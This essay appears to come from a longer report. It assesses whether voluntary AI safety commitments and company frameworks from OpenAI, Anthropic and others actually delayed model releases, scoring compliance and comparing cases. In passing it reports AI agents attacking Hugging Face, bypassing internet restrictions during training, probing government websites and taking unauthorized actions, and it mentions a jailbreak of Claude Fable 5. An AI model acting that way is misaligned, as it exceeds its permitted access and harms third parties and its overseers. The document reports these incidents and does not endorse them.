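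President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models during training and deployment. The controls should also keep models from hacking other people's systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will check that the controls work, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Because the Accord covers training, it applies to incidents like OpenAI's in July, which fell outside the 2023 promise to red-team public releases.

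But the auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, not whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or testing method.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, more later | 6 |
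| **Main duty** | test models and report on them | publish a framework with thresholds | run and audit internal controls |
| **Outside role** | experts help with red-teaming | outside evaluations "as appropriate" | auditor checks the controls |
| **Could block a release** | no | yes, by the company's own thresholds | no |

It is too early to judge the Accord. On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by January 31.

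Voluntary promises may acquire some legal force anyway. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that such promises can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Someone harmed by a model could then argue that its developer was negligent for having no outside auditor when all its competitors had one.

### Scoring the White House commitments

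*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming, and scored all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

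| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

xAI isn't in the table because it didn't sign. The six companies at the top were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Some of the gap is because the commitments fit some companies less well. Several of the other ten hardly train their own models. Apple had also signed only five months before the scoring.

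The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% can be right. No company met more than two of the three indicators, so the five that scored anything could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%. The second-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report faults, at 34%. More worrying for safety testing, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the White House list. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models.

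A company can score zero without having broken its word. Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies never agreed to show the public what they were doing, and a company may have good reason to keep the security of its weights secret. So the scores probably understate what some companies do. The scores may also be too generous, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for instance, got its point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

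The two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the cases, when two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy". A company can also easily claim to have kept a promise that trained readers interpret differently.

In 2024, journalists at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. Their review found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting, and Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree. Neither assessment shows whether the promises changed anything, since the companies might have tested their models anyway. A company could also score 100% without ever having held back a model, because none of the 30 indicators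 covers that.

### What the frameworks bind a company to

The safety frameworks that followed Seoul should be easier to hold a company to, since they are supposed to set out in advance what it will do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%.

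The table shows the median score for each of the four parts of the assessment, and what a company would score if it copied the best rival's practice on each criterion.

| Part | Median | Copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
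| Overall | 18% | 54% |

These percentages are low partly because the frameworks are measured against standards from aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their rules. The difference between 18% and 54% is harder to excuse, since at least one AI company has already written down each of the practices that make up the higher figure. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without any new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, for example.

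Anthropic's 34% here is compatible with its 80% on the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues scored evidence of companies' conduct against fairly easy promises, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in companies' frameworks against a demanding standard. A company might do more or less than its framework says.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. A proper statement would give a probability and a severity, such as no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The frameworks mostly used words like "severe" or "acceptable" instead, and most described drastic steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

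The wording of a commitment determines whether anyone can show that a company broke it. In the earlier example, a developer's filter had to withstand 100 hours of attack and failed on the third day. Releasing the model that week would put the public in the same danger whatever the framework's wording. If the wording is "we will not release until the filter passes", the release is a clear violation. If it is "we may consider delaying release where risks are severe", the developer can release the model and truthfully claim that it considered a delay.

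Legal penalties could make this worse by giving companies a reason to keep their promises vague. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. To counter this incentive, the law would need to set some minimum content for the frameworks.

Other groups publish broader scorecards, including the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas. These scorecards can be useful for comparing companies, but they are limited by the same lack of inside information.

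### Broken promises and late documents

Some clear breaches do exist, though most of the documented ones are small. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported that it had fallen short in four ways. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the tests that the policy named without updating the policy.
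- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- Tests in one field weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic says that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could hardly have found most of it. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. Anthropic said that the short interval forced rushed work and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. These reasons are sensible, but a company that sets its own rules can turn a breach into compliance by changing them.

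Companies fell further short on the Seoul deadline. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve developers worldwide that had published a framework, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories had not, unless they had published something the researchers didn't count as one. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't release it until August.

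Developers were also slow to keep an earlier promise about outside testing. At a British summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government said the agreements "speak for themselves". The UK institute did later test models from several developers.

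It is harder to judge whether a missing safety report breaks a commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. The model was among the strongest in the world, so the White House commitment to publish a report almost certainly applied. But that commitment sets no deadline, so Google could still say that it had kept it.

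In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. This is consistent with the 2023 commitments, which exempt models that don't advance the frontier. People who called the release a broken promise were really objecting to how little the commitments required.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The original version allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, regardless of what rivals did.

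The April 2025 version added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

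This exception, like the wider case against one company holding back alone, is easier to defend for misuse than for accidents inside the company. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against their competitors' and warned that this could lower standards across all of them. If every developer only has to be slightly more careful than the most careless one, the most careless effectively sets the standard for all. The condition that OpenAI must announce any adjustment is a real protection, because outsiders can at least see the standard fall. But OpenAI alone decides whether the other three conditions hold.

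### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's first framework was stricter. In the October 2024 version, the company reaffirmed its "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It sorted safeguards into numbered levels and required the next level up for any model that crossed a capability threshold.

The first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal the model. Anthropic said the danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees capable of theft. That may well be true, but the timing is suspicious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling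 Policy v3*, complains in general terms that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the general pledge. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic does promise to keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. It still promises to delay, but only in an appendix and only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

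| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it loses its significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

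The first two rows don't cover the case where Anthropic has a close rival that is careless, so the policy doesn't promise any delay then. This is also the most likely case, because leads at the frontier are short and one careless developer is enough to rule out the second row. The policy makes some sense as a bargaining position, since the second row is the kind of conditional promise that helps in an assurance game. But that promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about every rival, which it will rarely have.

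Besides arguing that lone restraint doesn't help, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were out by the time such trials finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

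Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but chose to admit the problem instead. Easy definitions would have been worse, because the pledge would have looked intact while meaning nothing. But Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author concedes that the policy could easily seem like a binding promise. Anthropic's new policy text supports that impression, since it says the earlier policy committed the company "without regard to" what other developers did. Both descriptions can be accurate,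 because the pledge applied unconditionally while it stood, but Anthropic could withdraw it at any time.

On this evidence, Anthropic rewrote its promise rather than breaking it. It says it hadn't yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead. Zvi reads the change as Anthropic "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on its own judgement that benefits exceed risks. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But every company already has that freedom, and the old pledge was meant to limit Anthropic's discretion over when to pause.

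The new policy does give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic must publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases must let independent experts read them almost unredacted and comment publicly. In April, it also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. In effect, Anthropic replaced much of a requirement that could block releases with a duty to disclose. A critical review might embarrass the company into delaying a release, but reviewers can't require a delay, and they have 30 days to comment after receiving a report.

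The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fourth update since February, and it still had the appendix on competitors. Under version 3.0, the board has to approve any change after consulting the trust, and the company has to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The company doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could withdraw a safeguard requirement and release a model that didn't meet it on the same day.

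## Have commitments changed when models are released?

A company that can rewrite its promises overnight may still keep them, and if it does, some models should come out later than planned. Before a late model counts as evidence for this, it has to pass a test with five parts:

- Did the company have an earlier date in mind?
- How long was the delay?
- What triggered it?
- Did a published commitment require it?
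- Could something else explain it, such as a technical fault, an accident, a government order or a wish for publicity?

The earlier date, when the model would have been released without the safety tests, is the hardest part to establish. Suppose a company planned to release a model on May 1, spends all of May on safety tests and releases it on June 1. If its engineers also needed until May 25 to make the model cheap enough to sell, the tests delayed the release by only a week, although the company can truthfully say that it spent a month on safety. Outsiders who know only the June date can't work out how long the tests took or how much they delayed the release.

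### Delays before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. OpenAI had no safety framework at the time and hadn't announced an earlier date for the full model, so we can't tell how much of the nine months was a delay. The decision also brought the company a lot of attention. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, counts it as the first in a long series of well-timed warnings and notes that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2.

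Anthropic held back the first Claude in the summer of 2022, a year before it published a framework. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei feared the consequences of releasing it and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Time estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. No written rule required the delay, but Anthropic had about 50 people and may also have been poorly prepared to serve the public.

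The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better evidence for frameworks. In February 2025, just before the release, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Under the company's framework, a model with that ability needed stronger protection, and if the protection wasn't ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model or postpone it. Amodei ordered more tests, although rivals were about to release models and he was closing an investment round at a valuation of more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) takes this account from Bloomberg, which relied partly on Amodei's own words. If this account is accurate, a written policy delayed the release by a few days.

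OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model it had planned to release in June 2025. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't withdraw it if something goes wrong. In June, Altman moved the release to later in the summer because of an unexpected research result, and in July he postponed it again, this time for extra safety tests. The model came out on August 5, about three weeks after the July target. OpenAI's framework called for tests of dangerous abilities, so it may have contributed to the second delay, but it had nothing to do with the first.

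### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and called it too dangerous for the general public. In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also claims in his November essay that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead at many points for the sake of its mission.

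The lead was probably real. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on a general capability index than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken Anthropic about six months. A company that far ahead can wait four months without falling far behind, if at all.

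No published commitment clearly required the wait. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge in February, so it seems to have used its own discretion. It could also expect publicity from describing its product as too powerful to sell, although going four months without general sales was expensive. The precaution wasn't wholly effective. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

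### Orders from the government

In June, the White House imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from offering two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to thezvi in *AI #173*. The administration cited a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported. Fable refused to hack a server, but it would repair faulty code on request, and anyone who compared the two versions could find the weakness and exploit it.

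Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Thezvi doubts that anyone could fix it, because a model that writes secure code has to recognise insecure code. He adds that the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses. Fable was still suspended on the seventh day.

The government clearly caused this suspension. Amodei had told officials that he saw no need to withdraw the model, so neither a commitment nor a change of mind at Anthropic can explain it. The suspension came after the release, when customers already depended on the model. The government can act within hours, but specialists dispute its grounds for doing so here. Government intervention also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

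### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, OpenAI said that it was pausing some work because its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

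OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. It hadn't announced an earlier date, so the pause may have delayed the release by about two weeks or not at all. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at that level, so it probably affected what OpenAI released more than when. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company had good reason to be careful with Astra even without a framework.

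A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. News reports disagree about the reason. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both explanations involve incidents rather than a model crossing a capability threshold.

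On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Reuters reported that the company had planned to release it in October. The planned release and the failed tests make this the best recent example of testing that stopped a release.

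OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on November 9, and news of the launch appeared before the end of November. OpenAI must therefore have released GPT-6.2 Astra six to nine weeks after cancelling its predecessor. Depending on when in October GPT-6 Astra was due, customers got a new Astra between nine days and two months later than planned. The new model was also better and 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay rather than a cancellation, which now seems more accurate from a customer's point of view.

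OpenAI had also kept GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the same generation, on sale, so it cancelled only the most capable version. It is unclear whether a published commitment required that cancellation. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 for risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed because it didn't reliably stay within users' limits, which isn't on that list. OpenAI may have applied a standard that isn't among its published thresholds, and it was under pressure from its own incidents at the time. It may also have known that a better model was nearly ready, in which case it had much less to lose by cancelling.

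### Anthropic's pauses and Meta's delay

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, put pretraining researchers on safeguards, and stopped work on new product features. The teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Those criteria made the pause stricter than one with a fixed end date, though Anthropic itself decided whether a team had met them.

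The timing shows how little outsiders can learn from public statements. In mid-August, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. If "several weeks" means at least three, its own pause had already begun by then. Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, the day after it disclosed the pause, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

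At the end of November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would release no new frontier models to the general public until it was better at detecting misuse, and that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said the setbacks had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News.

The pause can't have delayed releases much by then. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 48 days after Opus 5.5. A similar interval would have put its next model around December 27, so the pause would show in the release dates only if it lasted into the new year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models, whose training had ended between July and October. But some of them may have come out on November 9, and a company can also keep a model internal because it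 costs too much to run.

The pretraining delay has an earlier date, November, but only Anthropic's own documents mention it. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus of October 26 disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The decision was therefore at least five weeks old when Amodei published his essay on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading. Publicity may explain why he wrote about the delay then, but it explains the decision less well. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary.

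Anthropic's framework probably didn't require this delay. Under it, the company commits to a delay mainly when it is clearly ahead or when every comparable rival has strong protections, and Anthropic could hardly claim either in the autumn of 2026.

Meta also said that it had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He therefore had a reason to present an ordinary delay as proof that companies can be trusted to act alone. Without an original release date or a description of the fault, the delay is weak evidence that commitments change when models are released.

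### Releases that went ahead

Models have also crossed thresholds without any visible delay. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need Anthropic's third level of safeguards, and the company released it with those safeguards in place. A framework should work this way if the developer prepares early.

But Anthropic may also have avoided a delay by rewriting an earlier promise. In 2023, it had promised to define the fourth level, including tests that would give early warning of more dangerous abilities, by the time it reached the third. By May 2025, it had described the fourth level's capability thresholds but not those tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had revised the policy in October 2024.

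OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after it crossed several thresholds, including "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model to reach "High" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Such filters do little to address faster AI research inside OpenAI.

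Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account that should carry limited weight. The releases show that a company can support a joint slowdown without slowing down on its own. They don't prove that Google neglected its tests, since a company can produce several models from one round of pretraining.

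Competition can also bring a release forward. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 after what insiders called an urgent push to answer Google's Gemini 3, released in November. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that Altman had paused other projects to speed up the work. Companies publicise safety delays much more readily than rushed releases, so a list of announced delays makes the industry look more cautious than it is.

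### The cases compared

| Case | Earlier date | Delay | Trigger | Required by a published commitment? | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | none announced | up to 9 months | fear of misuse | no | publicity |
| First Claude, 2022 | unclear | over 3 months | fear of harm and of a race | no | small company |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | yes, internal | days | warning about weapons | yes, in effect | none obvious |
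| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | June, then July | 3 weeks after July target | extra safety tests | partly | research result (first delay) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | unclear | about 4 months | dangerous abilities | probably not | long lead, publicity |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | already on sale | at least a week | government order | no | none needed |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | unclear | 2 weeks or less | cybersecurity rating | partly | July attack |
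| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | October | 9 days to 2 months, until successor | failed internal test | unclear | incidents, better model coming |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | unclear | unclear | safety and security | unclear | argument against a joint slowdown |
| Anthropic's release pause, 2026 | unclear | open-ended | weak detection of misuse | unclear | cost of running the models |
| Anthropic's next pretraining, 2026 | November | at least 6 weeks | security and alignment | probably not | stock listing, publicity |

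OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's summer pause aren't in the table because neither has a known effect on a particular release.

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes every part of the test, and the evidence for that comes largely from the company. The open-weight model is the only one for which the public clearly had even a rough release date in advance. Companies could improve this evidence with little effort by giving an outside evaluator their planned release dates and explaining each change when they make it.

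### What the intervals between releases can show

Another approach is to check whether the gaps between all releases grew after companies adopted frameworks, but a regular delay hardly changes those gaps. Suppose a company finishes a model every 50 days, on days 0, 50 and 100, and tests each one for 14 days. The releases fall on days 14, 64 and 114, still 50 days apart. Only the gap before the first tested release is longer. The gaps grow permanently only if each delay also pushes back the next model, for example because the same researchers have to work on both.

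A crude comparison suggests that releases have sped up rather than slowed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the main frameworks existed. Time considers Claude 3, released in March 2024, the best public model of its day by some measures, so the lead took roughly a year to pass to another company. Epoch AI found that the median lead since then has lasted only about seven weeks.

The shorter gaps between releases are not evidence that frameworks made companies faster, because after 2023 there were also more serious competitors, and they had more computing power. Some gaps shrank because companies released smaller improvements more often. To allow for this, the next table divides the gain in capability by the time it took. The release dates and scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The table covers four, but not all, of the models that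 led Epoch AI's index when they came out.

| Model | Release | Score | Months since previous row | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 21 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 8 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 13 | 15.7 |

Released models improved faster while frameworks were spreading, and even after the pauses of 2026 began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. An advance of that size could easily hide the effect of a few weeks of safety delays.

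Even a lasting delay would be hard to detect. Suppose the gaps between releases average seven weeks with a standard deviation of five weeks (a guess). To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-week increase at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 98 gaps before the change and 98 after it. At one model every seven weeks, that is more than 13 years of releases on each side. Detecting a six-week increase would take only about 11 gaps on each side.

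A better study would measure the time from the end of training to the release. It could also compare companies that adopted frameworks early with those that adopted them late, such as xAI, to separate the effect of the frameworks from the general speed-up. Developers rarely publish when training ends, so researchers would need their cooperation.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, where its staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training and computing, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high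 as 3 times.

The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

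Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Any such estimate also depends on the starting point. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's own earlier calculations, from when Mythos Preview was new. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began one release later, with Opus 4.6, because a single large jump then dominated a very short period. METR's longer period makes its figure more trustworthy than the 4.28, but the index is still weighted towards tasks with answers that are easy to check. Tech Trenches complains that several Claude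 models got worse at ordinary programming during the same year, which could be true even if progress on the index sped up.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

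Nearly all of Anthropic's delays fell in the year when its internal progress was about twice as fast as before. The company withheld Mythos, lost Fable for at least a week and paused some training in the summer. The first two could hardly have slowed progress much, because holding back a release doesn't stop research. Even if the summer pause had stopped all progress for four weeks, it would have reduced the year's progress by only about 8%, from 2 times the old rate to 1.85. METR's range is far too wide to detect a difference that small. The review ended before the November pretraining delay could have had much effect.

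Thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its earlier pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A company can therefore look slower to the public while its internal work speeds up. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". METR's review supports his claim about Anthropic's research.

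Anthropic's framework may also be tested again. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, thezvi reports. In November, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands under the policy. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, its conditional promise to delay becomes relevant, but the policy still wouldn't require a delay while a close rival is careless.

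### Commitments, incidents and government pressure

Incidents explain the training pauses better than commitments do. OpenAI and Anthropic had had safety frameworks since 2023, but they announced these pauses only in August 2026. OpenAI's announcement came about five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's came about a month after it disclosed its own break-ins. By then, there was new evidence of danger, and the companies faced the prospect of angry customers and regulators. Their frameworks had not become stricter that summer, and Anthropic had loosened its own in February.

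Commitments may still have worked indirectly. OpenAI's framework gave its staff a reason to test Astra's cyber abilities and set a level at which to restrict those abilities, and Anthropic's led it to prepare safeguards before Opus 4 was ready. If a framework makes a company start safety work earlier, the benefit won't appear as a delay. But the only evidence that a published commitment by itself moved a release date is a shift of a few days in 2025. Commitments may have contributed in some other cases.

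Government pressure certainly interrupted sales of Fable 5. Its effect on the other decisions is harder to judge. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Altman signed the White House Accord, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. The accord and the investigation may both have encouraged caution, but the failed test is enough to explain the cancellation, and the administration publicly opposed slowing AI down.

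None of these causes explains the longest delays well. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, and Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months and the first Claude for at least three. No published commitment clearly required any of these delays. At the time of each decision, rivals weren't selling anything much better, so waiting probably seemed to carry little competitive risk. A lead doesn't make a company cautious, and the companies may have sincerely feared harm each time. But these cases suggest that managers' judgement and a comfortable lead have so far delayed releases for longer than written commitments have.

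## What have companies done when binding rules were proposed, and whom do the rules favour?

Because a company can rewrite its own promises, lawmakers in several places have tried to replace them with legal duties. A company that says it favours regulation must then decide whether to support a particular bill. Anyone can compare its letters and political spending with its general statements.

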